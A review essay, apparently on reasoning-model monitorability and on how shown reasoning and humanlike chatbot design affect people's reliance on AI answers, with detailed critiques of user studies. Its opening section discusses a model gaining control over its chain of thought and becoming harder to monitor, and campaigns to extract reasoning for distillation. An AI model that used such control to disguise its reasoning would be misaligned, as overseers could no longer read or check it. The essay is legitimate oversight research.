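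In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that leading models had little control over the form of their reasoning, which suggested that they would struggle to disguise it. That finding is already out of date. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's report on a later model, GPT-6 Astra, which has substantially more control over its reasoning than its predecessors and is harder to monitor.

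OpenAI attributes the decline to Astra's greater ability, not to direct pressure on the reasoning. Astra uses fewer reasoning tokens, which leaves a monitor with less to read. It also uses a small amount of recurrent depth, a limited form of latent reasoning in which the model repeats some of its internal computation before writing the next token. OpenAI believes this has done little harm to monitorability so far. *Astra is hard to monitor* disputes the explanation based on ability, arguing that the decline is larger than the trend in ability would predict.

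The UK's AI Security Institute estimated that Astra, without written reasoning, can do mathematics tasks that take a person about 30 minutes. This time horizon is well above the trend for earlier OpenAI models. The institute warned that the model might have seen some of the test material in training, which would inflate the estimate. If the estimate is roughly right, the boundary that Korbak and colleagues rely on has moved a long way. Developers would want to monitor many of the tasks that take a skilled person half an hour.

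### What companies show to users

Most users cannot check this for themselves, because the company decides what they see. Anyone who runs a model with public weights, such as DeepSeek-R1 or OpenAI's GPT-OSS, can read every token it writes and choose whether to show other people the reasoning, the final answer or both. Companies that keep their weights private can show users the full reasoning, a summary or none of it.

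Google does not normally show Gemini's full reasoning, partly to make the model harder for competitors to copy. Android Authority's *Can you clone Gemini by asking it enough questions?* (2026) explains that a competitor can train its own system to imitate a model's answers, a practice called distillation, and that detailed reasoning is especially valuable for this. Google said that one campaign had sent Gemini more than 100,000 prompts to try to extract its reasoning. It detected the campaign and strengthened its protections. In *Massive Regression*, a thread on Google's developer forum, users complained that the detailed reasoning had vanished from AI Studio, the company's site for building with its models.

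Roytburg and colleagues point out that monitoring and distillation both depend on whether a weaker model can use a stronger one's reasoning. Text that helps a weaker monitor follow a stronger model will therefore tend to help a competitor copy that model. This conflict between making reasoning easy to monitor and making it hard to copy has little to do with accuracy. A company can avoid the conflict by keeping the reasoning legible to its own monitors and hiding it from everyone else, but outsiders then have to trust the company's account of what the text contains.

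Hiding the text helps faithfulness in one way, by weakening the pressure to make reasoning look safe, which concerns Korbak and colleagues. Customers can read a summary instead. But a summary can be fluent when the original is not, so a user who read a tidy summary of GPT-5's stranger passages could not tell that the model had written anything odd.

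## How shown reasoning affects people's judgement of answers

Developers read a model's reasoning mainly to look for misconduct, but most users want to know whether the answer is right. In several experiments, people accepted more answers when they saw reasoning or an explanation. This helps them only if the extra answers they accept are mostly right, and common measures such as trust and agreement cannot distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

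### Trust, agreement and appropriate reliance

Trust is an attitude, while reliance is a behavior. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) points out that people may also rely on a system to save time or effort, so trust and reliance need not change together. In *PaperTrail* (2026), for example, 26 participants used an interface that matched the claims in an AI's answers about research papers with evidence. They trusted the language model less than they did with an ordinary interface, but the researchers detected no change in how much they relied on it. With so few participants, the study could have missed a modest change.

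Agreement is the share of a system's answers that a person accepts. It measures behaviour, but *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) explains that someone who complies with an accurate system will have high agreement and good results without judging any answers. To measure appropriate reliance, researchers have to count agreement with right and wrong answers separately. The names in this table come from *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026).

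| | Person accepts the answer | Person rejects the answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI is right | Correct adherence | Detrimental override, or underreliance |
| AI is wrong | Detrimental adherence, or overreliance | Corrective override |

Let a be the share of right answers that people accept, w the share of wrong answers that they accept, and r the share of the AI's answers that are right. Then

share of correct decisions = r · a + (1 − r) · (1 − w)

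The difference a − w shows how well people tell right answers from wrong ones. It is zero for someone who accepts everything.

Correct decisions can increase while this difference stays almost the same. With one interface in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, participants accepted 67.8% of right advice and 56.2% of wrong advice. With a richer interface, they accepted 77.4% and 64.6%, so the difference rose only from 11.6 to 12.8 points. By the formula above, accepting more advice raised correct decisions from about 62% to 67%, because the AI was right 75% of the time. If it had been right only 25% of the time, the same change in behaviour would have reduced correct decisions from about 50% to 46%.

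### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, separated the effects of explanations and sources. They gave 308 people eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether lungs or skin contain a higher percentage of water. Each question came with an answer from a fictional language model, Theta. Participants did not know that half of Theta's answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, three links to sources, both, or neither. The researchers produced the explanations post hoc, by asking ChatGPT why a given answer was correct, even when it was not.

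| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct decisions (AI right 50% of the time) | Correct decisions if the AI were right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

The last two columns are calculated with the formula, and the calculation for the final column assumes that people's acceptance rates for right and wrong answers would stay the same if the AI were more accurate. People who saw only an answer accepted wrong answers more often than right ones because Kim and colleagues had chosen questions that most people get wrong.

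Explanations made people more confident and more likely to accept answers, whether right or wrong. Sources made people accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. When the AI was right half the time, people made the most correct decisions with sources alone, but with a much more accurate AI, they would do better with both sources and an explanation.

The sources were real and mostly accurate, so worse sources might not have helped. People opened at least one link in only about a quarter of cases, and 189 of the 308 participants never opened any. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't open any. Part of that gap may be because careful people are more likely to open links.

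Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People still accepted 69.7% of wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent ones. The researchers did not assign the contradictions at random, so the three questions may have differed in other ways. If the contradictions did cause the difference, rewriting a model's reasoning to read more smoothly could remove a warning that helps some people reject wrong answers.

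Kim and colleagues also watched 16 people think aloud as they used ChatGPT. Nine thought its responses showed somewhat faithfully how it had reached its answers, in some cases because it had set out a solution step by step. Three people who knew a lot about language models firmly rejected this idea.

### Full reasoning, summaries and arguments on both sides

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested how a reasoning model's own text affects people's judgement of its answers. The participants were high-school graduates who knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. They saw eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, of which DeepSeek-R1 had answered four correctly and four incorrectly. Participants earned 25 cents each time they correctly judged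 whether an answer was right.

Each of the five groups had 25 people. One group saw only the answers. The other four also saw, respectively, R1's full reasoning, a summary of it, an explanation of why the answer was right, and arguments for the answer followed by arguments against it. A different model, DeepSeek-V3, wrote the explanations and the two-sided arguments.

Palod and colleagues report recall, which is the share of right answers that participants accepted (a), and accuracy, the share of all their judgements that were correct. Since half of R1's answers were right, accuracy is (a + 1 − w) / 2, and the share of wrong answers accepted is

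w = 1 + a − 2 × accuracy

For people who saw only the answers, this gives 1 + 0.609 − 2 × 0.538 = 0.533.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted (calculated) | Correct judgements | Share of accepted answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.9% | 53% | 53.8% | 47.3% |
| Full reasoning | 76.0% | 55% | 60.4% | 41.9% |
| Summary | 64.6% | 52% | 56.2% | 43.6% |
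| One-sided explanation | 75.0% | 58% | 58.3% | 43.9% |
| Arguments on both sides | 67.7% | 47% | 60.4% | 40.9% |

Palod and colleagues report figures that do not support two of their conclusions well. The first is that reasoning and one-sided explanations significantly increased false trust, and the second is that only two-sided arguments really helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. They define false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong, shown in the last column, and it was highest for people who saw no explanation. They attribute this to the participants' limited knowledge, but participants in the other conditions had the same limits.

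The share of wrong answers accepted is a better measure of overreliance, and it hardly changed when people saw the full reasoning. The calculated rate rose by two points, but the rates the paper reports directly are almost identical, at 54.2% without the reasoning and 54.0% with it. Full reasoning and two-sided arguments also produced the same accuracy, with a difference a − w of about 21 points for both, compared with 8 points for the answer alone. People who saw the reasoning accepted many more right answers than people who saw only the answer. Those who saw both sides accepted somewhat more right answers and fewer wrong ones, so two-sided arguments would be preferable where accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one.

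Differences this small could easily be due to chance. Each condition produced about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so the margin of error on a difference between two conditions is about 14 percentage points. The apparent benefit of two-sided arguments was only 6 or 7 points. Reliably detecting a difference of 7 points would take about 800 judgements in each condition, or 200 people judging four wrong answers each. Full reasoning raised the share of right answers accepted from 61% to 76%, which is just large enough to be unlikely to arise by chance. But that calculation treats one person's four judgements as independent, and this is only one of several comparisons. The experiment gives some evidence that full reasoning makes people accept more right answers, but its effect on wrong ones remains unclear.

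The two-sided arguments may also have had little to do with the particular answer. For a calculus problem that R1 had solved correctly, the arguments against the answer listed mistakes someone could have made, such as getting a sign wrong, without pointing to any in the solution. Such a list might make people more cautious in general. Showing people alternatives may not be enough to prevent overreliance. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people who saw a model's two candidate answers still adopted the model's suggestion 61% of the time when it was wrong and 77% of the time when it was right.

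Palod and colleagues also asked whether the text had helped participants understand how the AI reached its answer. Participants said yes most often for the one-sided explanations (83%), compared with 56.5% for R1's reasoning, even though DeepSeek-V3 wrote those explanations after seeing only the question and R1's answer. Similarly, in an experiment by Sharma and colleagues that the paper cites, people trusted responses with unfaithful explanations as much as those with genuine ones when they saw the two separately.

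Participants accepted 87% of R1's answers when they found its reasoning helpful and 36% when they did not. The paper's accuracy and false-trust figures imply that about 45% of the answers in the first group were wrong, compared with 56% in the second. Participants relied heavily on whether the reasoning seemed helpful, although this was at best a weak guide to whether the answer was right.

### When people know something the AI does not

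A person who oversees an AI may contribute most by knowing something the AI doesn't. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) tested whether people still use such knowledge after reading the AI's reasoning. In the study, 752 people acted as hiring managers and decided whether to hire candidates rated from 1 to 5 on education and experience. A formula determined the right decision, and participants could roughly infer it from ten past cases.

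After 20 candidates, participants began to see a third rating, for how well the candidate's personality suited the job. This rating counted for more than either of the others. The AI never had it, and the researchers told participants so. The researchers had designed the task so that the AI would be more accurate than people without the third rating but less accurate than people with it.

For each candidate, participants made an initial decision, saw the AI's recommendation and then made a final decision. One group saw only a message that the AI was thinking. Another saw a brief line of reasoning, and a third saw an extensive version with three lines of reasoning that reached the same conclusion. The text was edited from output by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

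| | No reasoning | Brief reasoning | Extensive reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI before the third rating | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreement with the AI after the third rating | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Gain in accuracy after the third rating | 18.2 points | 16.2 points | 15.0 points |

All three groups used the new information, agreeing with the AI less often and making better decisions. However, agreement fell less and accuracy improved less among those who saw reasoning. Laziness is an unlikely explanation, because everyone had to make an initial decision before seeing the recommendation. Brief reasoning affected agreement about as much as extensive reasoning, so shortening the text would probably not solve the problem.

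The effect is small. Four points of agreement is one decision in 25, and the largest shortfall in accuracy gain, 3.2 points, is about one in 30. Some of that shortfall may come from higher accuracy in the first half, which makes the gain smaller even if final accuracy is the same. Chen and colleagues say that reasoning modestly improved decisions in the first half, when following the AI was a good strategy. If reasoning raised first-half accuracy by one point, for example, extensive reasoning would have lowered second-half accuracy by 2.2 points instead of 3.2.

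The experiment measured agreement, although the paper's title refers to trust. Agreement is more informative here than usual, because people who had the third rating should have overruled the AI more often. The result may not carry over to experts such as doctors, who might be more confident in their own knowledge or more easily persuaded by an AI that uses the language of their field.

### Whether readers notice errors in the reasoning

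Reading the reasoning can help people reject a wrong answer if they notice where it goes wrong. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) planted errors in an AI's reasoning to see how often this happens. Each of 800 people saw one everyday situation, described in a picture and text, with the AI's judgement of whether it was morally acceptable and the reasoning behind it. Some of the reasoning was sound. The rest left out an important premise or observation, contradicted itself or included an invented detail. Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, then rated their agreement with the judgement and their trust in the system from 1 to 7.

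| Reasoning | Participants who reported an error | Agreement | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| With an omission | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| With a contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| With an invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

People noticed most contradictions and inventions, and trusted the system less when the reasoning contained them. They missed most omissions. Participants who did not notice an error rated their agreement at 4.08 and their trust at 3.12, close to the ratings for sound reasoning, while those who reported one gave 3.30 and 1.99. Everyone answered the question about errors before giving these ratings, so reporting an error may itself have lowered them. The question may also have prompted people to read more critically than they normally would.

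Park and colleagues found that omissions were also the most common error in reasoning from six AI models, appearing in roughly 56% to 68% of the texts. AI judges often missed them too. A judge told to look for errors in general caught 31% of omissions. When the instruction described the types of error, the judge caught 79% with the same rate of false alarms. Telling it to look specifically for omissions raised this to 90%, but it then reported errors in half of the sound texts.

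These omissions left a gap in the argument, so a careful reader had a chance of spotting them. In the hint tests, the reasoning could leave out the hint that had decided the answer and still be a complete argument for it, so a reader who wasn't told about the hint would have no gap to notice.

The researchers also varied the tone by adding words such as "definitely" or "perhaps". Participants reported an error in 40.5% of confident texts, 47.0% of neutral ones and 50.4% of hesitant ones, while agreement and trust hardly changed. Park and colleagues conclude that a confident tone makes people less critical. However, these figures seem to include errors reported in sound reasoning, since their average of 46% is close to the 48% average for all four kinds of reasoning and well below the 58% for the three flawed kinds. A confident tone may therefore have reduced these false alarms as well as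 real detections.

The format of the reasoning may also affect how well people find errors. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) showed 50 people GPT-5 solutions in six formats. Some of the solutions contained a planted error. People located 95.5% of the errors in ordinary step-by-step reasoning and 57.1% in solutions that began with a plan. They also reported errors in 7.7% of correct step-by-step solutions and 19.2% of correct solutions that began with a plan, but in a sample of this size that is a difference of only about three people.

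Participants in Lim and colleagues' study preferred the plan by only 13 votes to 11, and they rated the step-by-step format highest for ease of understanding and willingness to rely on it. This is weak support for the claim, which Lim and colleagues emphasize, that the format people liked best was not the one that helped them most. The large gap in locating errors is better evidence, but it may partly reflect how easy each planted error was to find, because the wording and length of the solutions differed between formats.

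### How people question answers in real conversations

Experiments usually require people to judge every answer, but ordinary users can carry on without doing so. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) examined what users do when nobody asks them to judge. They collected 489,283 AI responses, each with the user's next message, from two sets of conversations, one shared publicly and the other contributed with users' agreement. In 368,644 cases, the user was replying to a claim or recommendation that could be checked.

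An AI model classified these replies as checking if the user asked for evidence or confirmation, challenging if they disputed the answer or offered a correction, and accepting if they continued without doing either. Users checked or challenged 28.7% of answers overall, but more than 70% in the most critical tenth of conversations with at least five such exchanges.

The ratio of challenges to acceptances was 1.28 times as high after responses that included reasoning text as after other responses, adjusting for topic, model, length and other factors. The ratio of checks to acceptances was 1.21 times as high, but this estimate was too uncertain to rule out no difference. Reasoning text was associated more with challenging than with checking in the collection of shared conversations, but the reverse was true in the contributed collection.

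These results seem to conflict with the experiments, in which reasoning made people accept more answers. But nobody assigned the reasoning at random, and models may write more of it on difficult questions, where users have more grounds to object. The reasoning could also give users something specific to dispute. Biswas and Lin cannot separate these possibilities. They also do not know which answers were right, so they cannot tell whether a challenge corrected an error or rejected a good answer.

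Their records also miss reactions that users did not type. The data exclude users who accepted an answer and left, because the researchers needed a next message. A user who checked a fact elsewhere and then continued would count as having accepted the answer. Experiments avoid both problems but can change the behaviour they measure. Kim and colleagues found that people opened sources in 64% of cases in think-aloud sessions but only 26% in the online experiment.

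Observation can also show whether the help tested in an experiment is available in practice. Sources reduced overreliance the most in the experiment by Kim and colleagues, but Biswas and Lin found a web address in only 1.3% of responses. Some users may have seen links that the saved records did not keep. Biswas and Lin's automated count found that 31.9% of responses referred to research, experts or some other authority, although a small check suggested that about a third of those detections were wrong.

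## How humanlike design and wording affect trust

Written reasoning can make an AI system seem human, and so can a name, a voice, a friendly manner, or a news article that describes the system as thinking. Many researchers expect such cues to make people trust AI more than they should. Ibrahim and colleagues, for example, list several features of language models that can contribute to overreliance, and they treat humanlike output as the most fundamental.

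Studies of how humanlike design and wording affect trust vary or measure three different things, namely how humanlike a system's behaviour is, how humanlike other people's descriptions of it are, and which mental states users attribute to it. These do not always vary together. For example, a user may think a chatbot is highly intelligent without believing that it feels anything, however humanlike its behaviour is. The studies also measure different outcomes. Most record attitudes, a few record behaviour, and very few record how accurately people judge a system's answers.

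### Chatbots that behave more like people

*Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes on Engagement* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies with 3,500 people in ten countries. In one, 1,100 people chatted with OpenAI's GPT-4o for about four minutes on everyday topics such as food, knowing it was a chatbot. This study had no experimental conditions and measured only attitudes. Almost 68% of participants rated the chatbot as humanlike, and 75% rated it as conscious.

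The figure for consciousness may be high partly because the researchers asked about it. When participants explained in their own words why the chatbot did or did not seem human, 32% mentioned the flow of the conversation, 23% the speed of the replies, and fewer than 0.5% consciousness.

The other study was an experiment with 2,400 people, 400 in each of six countries. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues varied a chatbot's design and its sociability. In one design, the chatbot had a human emoji, a name such as Alex, informal language and uneven reply times. In the other, it had a robot emoji and quick, uniform replies. The chatbot was also either warm, empathetic and curious about the user, or factual and focused on the task. Each participant talked to one of the four resulting versions.

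Making both sets of features humanlike raised ratings of the chatbot's humanlikeness by 0.39 points on a five-point scale, but did not significantly change ratings of its intelligence, competence or consciousness.

To measure trust as behaviour, the researchers gave each participant 100 points, which they could exchange for money, and let them send any number to the chatbot. The chatbot received three times that number and decided how many to return. People sent almost exactly the same amount to the most and least humanlike versions. The sample was large enough to rule out an average difference of more than a fifth of a standard deviation. Self-reported trust did not rise significantly either. However, people engaged more with the most humanlike version, sending it more messages by a quarter of a standard deviation.

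The averages may hide differences between countries. Brazilians who talked to more humanlike versions of the chatbot wrote more, reported more trust, and were more inclined to use it again and to see it as a friend. In Japan, the version with humanlike design but a factual manner lowered reported trust and made people less inclined to use it again or see it as a friend.

These contrasts are weak evidence about either country. Each version had only about 100 users per country, and comparing the other three versions with the plainest one on six outcomes in six countries gives 108 results. About five would look significant by chance even if the design had no effect. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues present the country results as exploratory, but they are less cautious in their abstract, where they state that humanlike design made the chatbot seem more human in every country. The combined effect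 was significant in Brazil, Germany and the United States, but not in Egypt, India or Japan. Japanese participants may therefore have disliked the informal language or the uneven replies without finding the chatbot any more human.

The points game is also an unusual measure of trust. The researchers told participants that the chatbot aimed to maximize its own points, so sending it points meant relying on it to be generous despite that aim. A participant could decline to send points and still believe everything the chatbot said about cooking.

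### Speech, pronouns and warmth

In *Age and generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust in large language models*, Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues (2026) tested two narrower cues, a synthetic voice and the word "I", on 1,485 American adults. Participants submitted 20 ready-made questions about health, medication, careers, travel and cooking to what they took to be a language model. Some only read the answers, while others also heard a synthetic voice read them aloud. The answers began with either "Here's what I found" or "Here's what the system found".

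The outcomes were all attitudes or stated intentions. Speech raised ratings of humanlikeness by at most about half a point on a scale with a maximum of 25. People who heard the voice rated the answers as slightly more accurate, but did not rate the system as more trustworthy overall or say they would check its answers less often. Replacing "the system" with "I" had no detectable effect on any outcome. Cohn and colleagues suggest that participants may have stopped noticing an opening phrase they saw 20 times.

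All the answers in this experiment were accurate, as far as the researchers knew. Higher accuracy ratings were therefore closer to the truth, and the experiment could not show whether a voice also makes people believe wrong answers.

Differences between age groups suggest that seeing a system as humanlike and believing it are partly separate. People aged 58 to 77 found the system more humanlike than average but rated its answers as less accurate than average. Those aged 18 to 26 gave low ratings for both.

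*Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) varied the chatbot's character more strongly. Each of 115 people, mostly students, had 18 short exchanges with versions of Google's Gemini. The researchers set the chatbot's warmth and competence to low, medium or high for about half of the participants, and varied two kinds of empathy for the rest. This study also measured attitudes, on a seven-point scale.

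| Change from the lowest to the highest setting | Rated humanlikeness | Rated trust |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth | +1.31 | +0.60 |
| Competence | No significant effect | +2.31 |
| Recognizing the user's feelings | +0.37 | +0.50 |
| Appearing to share the user's feelings | +0.49 | No significant effect |

Warmth did the most to make the chatbot seem human. People's trust in it depended most on competence, which had almost four times as large an effect on trust as warmth did. The effect of competence is not evidence of misplaced trust, because people have good reason to trust a coherent chatbot more than an incoherent one.

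Longer acquaintance does not necessarily change this pattern. *How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes and Perceptions* reports a small experiment in which 52 people chatted with a friendly AI for five days and, in a separate condition, kept a journal. They rated AI as much more empathetic after the chats (68 compared with 52), but their trust in chatbots was about the same (3.30 compared with 3.25).

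Humanlike wording can even reduce reliance. "I'm not sure," for example, sounds more human than a flat assertion, but it also gives the user a reason for caution. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Kim and colleagues in which a search engine built on a language model gave wrong answers to medical questions and expressed doubt either in the first person or impersonally. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites the finding that first-person doubt can make people rely less on a model's answers.

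### Humanlike descriptions

People also form views of AI from what others write about it. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) had American participants read seven or eight pages about either language models or the recommendation systems used by shops and streaming services. Half the texts used anthropomorphic language. In one, for example, participants read that nobody fully understands how language models "think", while the plain version referred to the mechanisms behind them. The final sample was 815 people, including 97 who read a different text about the dangers of AI.

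Hou and colleagues measured attitudes rather than trust in any particular system. Before and after reading, participants answered questions about matters such as who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether humans could lose control of it and whether it will replace doctors and teachers. The researchers analysed 13 outcomes with Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. When they combined the data for both technologies, the results favoured little or no effect of anthropomorphic language on 12 outcomes and were inconclusive on the other.

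The text about dangers tested whether a single reading could change opinions at all. It made people more negative about AI's effect on society and less confident in safety testing. For the other 11 outcomes, even this text produced either evidence of no change or an unclear result. The test therefore shows that two of the questions were sensitive enough to detect a change, but it is weaker evidence that the others were. Hou and colleagues also note that small effects could build up over years of reading. They cite a 2024 experiment by Inie and colleagues, which found that anthropomorphic descriptions had no overall effect on trust.

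*Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication* (Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger, 2026) did find an effect of description in Germany, but it favoured machine-like wording. In the first experiment, 862 people read a news article about a chatbot that had answered patients' questions better than doctors. The article described the chatbot as empathetic and warm, as precise and objective, or in neutral terms. It also emphasized either the risks of AI or the progress it could bring. The experiment measured attitudes on seven-point scales.

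The main result is that machine-like wording raised trust by 0.48 points compared with neutral wording, but in the researchers' statistical model, this figure applies only to the article about risks. The effects for the article about progress also include the estimates for the interaction between wording and emphasis.

| Effect compared with neutral wording | Trust, article on risks | Trust, article on progress | Usefulness, article on risks | Usefulness, article on progress |
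|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-like wording | +0.48 | 0.00 | +0.45 | −0.16 |
| Humanlike wording | +0.28 | −0.12 | +0.20 | −0.16 |

Machine-like wording thus seems to have reassured people who had just read about risks, but not the others. Silva Luna and colleagues draw a similar conclusion. The evidence that machine-like wording works better than humanlike wording is even weaker. Among people who read the article on risks, trust differed by 0.20 points between the two wordings, which is less than the margin of error on either estimate (about 0.25).

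The wording also changed how competent the chatbot sounded, because calling a medical chatbot precise and objective presents it as good at its job, while calling it warm does not. Readers may have responded to that information rather than to how machinelike the chatbot seemed.

In the second experiment, 868 people asked a chatbot about brain–computer interfaces. This experiment varied the chatbot's behaviour instead of a description of it. One version, Kai, had a human picture and a warm style, and the other, InfoBot, had a picture of a chip and a terse style. People felt more of a personal connection with Kai, by about half a point out of seven, but their trust, again measured as an attitude, was no higher for Kai than for InfoBot.

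Silva Luna and colleagues argue that Kai raised trust indirectly, by making people feel that someone was present, but that other effects cancelled the gain. The indirect effect is uncertain because people rated presence and trust in the same questionnaire, and anyone who enjoyed the chat may have rated both highly. Either way, the total effect was close to zero, so a designer who replaced InfoBot with Kai would see little change in trust.

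### The minds that people attribute to AI

Users form beliefs about what a system can think or feel. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) reports that the way a system is described can influence these beliefs. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) studied 410 American adults to find out whether such beliefs predict behaviour.

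Each participant answered 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, they saw what they believed was ChatGPT's choice and could change their own. The advice came from earlier participants' answers, so it was right about 62% of the time, no more often than the people receiving it. Participants also rated ChatGPT from 1 to 100 on consciousness and on 20 mental capacities, which fell into two groups, intelligence (such as memory and reasoning) and experience (such as happiness and fear).

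Participants rated ChatGPT at 59 on average for intelligence and 12 for experience. Those who rated it higher for intelligence followed its advice more often, by roughly 3 percentage points for every 10 points on the scale, while those who rated it higher for experience did so slightly less often.

People who rated ChatGPT as more conscious reported more general trust in its advice (a correlation of 0.25) but did not follow its advice more often (−0.10). The data were about 50 times more likely if consciousness ratings and advice-taking were unrelated than if they rose together. A survey that asked only about trust would have suggested that belief in AI consciousness leads people to rely on AI.

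The study measured behaviour but did not vary how intelligent ChatGPT seemed, so people may have come to think it intelligent because they already relied on it. The results could also differ for relationship advice, where a capacity for emotion might seem more relevant than it does for population figures.

Participants' accuracy hardly changed, rising from 62.7% before the advice to 63.1% after it. ChatGPT's supposed choice conflicted with the participant's on about 15 of the 40 questions, and the participant switched on about nine of those. The helpful and harmful switches almost cancelled out, with an average gain of about 0.15 correct answers per person. So people who took more advice were not necessarily trusting ChatGPT too much, since following it was about as good a strategy as ignoring it.

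### Why the results are mixed

*Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems* (Abramson, Sora-Cardenas and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 33 studies published between January 2023 and June 2025. Only five were about anthropomorphism, and their results varied. In one, a mismatch between an agent's voice and its appearance did not affect trusting behaviour. In another, users who saw their voice assistant as more humanlike reported more trust in its integrity. In a third, warmth raised trust in a humanlike chatbot more than competence did, while competence had the larger effect for a machine-like one.

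Such differences arise partly because researchers do not measure the same thing. Of the 33 studies in the review, 12 did not define trust, and the other 21 drew their definitions from nine different sources. Twenty-four of the 33 relied entirely on participants' self-reports. Colombatto and colleagues found that reports and behaviour can point in different directions, and they cite earlier work in which humanlike agents affected reported trust more than behaviour.

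The humanlike cues also differ, and include emoji, voices, expressions of sympathy and admissions of doubt. The results are easier to reconcile if a cue raises trust mainly when it makes the system seem more capable. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues found that an emoji, a name and a warm manner did not affect ratings of competence or trust. Cohn and colleagues found that a voice slightly raised ratings of competence and accuracy, although the effect on competence did not hold up when they adjusted for education, race and gender. One study in the review likewise found that describing an AI as human affected whether people took its advice only after the researchers controlled for perceived competence. This explanation fits most of the evidence, but the researchers did not set out to test it, and the effect of warmth in Kadambi and colleagues' experiment suggests that it is incomplete.

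Medicine may be an exception. *Exploring trust factors in AI-healthcare integration*, a review of trust in medical AI, found four articles on humanlike traits, all of which concluded that these traits raise patients' trust. In *Eye-Tracked Visual Attention to Anthropomorphic Appearance and Empathic Responses*, 80 people gave much higher trust ratings to medical chatbots that looked more human and responded with empathy. Patients may reasonably see empathy as part of a doctor's competence. But these ratings only measure attitudes. Each participant also rated every version of the chatbot, which makes the differences conspicuous and may exaggerate their effect.

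### Whether humanlike AI causes misplaced trust

An experiment can show that humanlike design causes misplaced trust only if it varies the design, includes both right and wrong answers, and finds that people accept more of the wrong ones. None of the larger experiments did this. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues gave people no answers to judge, Cohn and colleagues used only accurate ones, and Silva Luna and colleagues asked people what they thought of the chatbot as a whole. The experiment on first-person doubt came closer because it included wrong answers, but its humanlike wording made people more cautious.

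The common claim is therefore mostly untested in its exact form. The weaker claim that humanlike design raises trust has been tested and does not hold as a general rule. There is better evidence that people feel more connected to a humanlike chatbot and talk to it for longer. Either effect could eventually lead to overreliance, for instance if someone comes to consult a friendly chatbot about decisions it handles badly.

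Most of the experiments would have missed that. They lasted minutes, concerned low-stakes topics and involved ordinary adults rather than children or people who were lonely or in crisis. A null result from a four-minute chat about food is weak evidence about someone who has confided in the same chatbot every night for a year. Some of the evidence is also ageing, since Schimmelpfennig and colleagues used a model from August 2024 and Colombatto and colleagues collected their data that summer.

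### From persona to reasoning

Findings about names, emojis and warmth carry over poorly to written reasoning, which, unlike a friendly name, looks like evidence that the system knows what it is doing. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that reasoning text can lead people to see a system as a thinker, but that they defer to it only if they also see it as competent, reliable or authoritative. If that is right, humanlike reasoning could raise trust where a humanlike persona does not, which would fit the experiments in which people accepted more answers after seeing reasoning.

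Reasoning can also lower trust. *Humanizing Machines* (2025) separates signs of mental activity, such as admitting errors and stating uncertainty, from other humanlike cues. It argues that these signs can keep users' expectations realistic but can backfire when a system displays more depth than the task needs. Reasoning, unlike a cue such as an emoji, may also contain a mistake that the reader can spot.

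The findings on wording carry over somewhat better, for instance to the first-person, conversational style of R1's reasoning. Cohn and colleagues found no effect of using "I", which suggests that the pronoun alone is unlikely to matter much, though the fixed opening phrase they tested is a much weaker cue than pages of text with "Hmm" and "wait". A more relevant study, in Abramson and colleagues' review, compared humanlike with non-humanlike explanations, measured trust through behaviour alone, and found no effect. A direct test would be to write the same solutions both as a person thinking aloud and as impersonal steps, and count how many right and wrong answers people accept with each style.

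Hou and colleagues' results are relevant to the objection to calling a model's text "thinking", because they suggest that the word does little to change readers' general opinions of AI in one sitting. But people reading an article are not deciding whether to believe an answer, and none of these experiments tested the label where users normally see it, next to an answer they are about to use.

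## Ways to separate the computation from the account given to people

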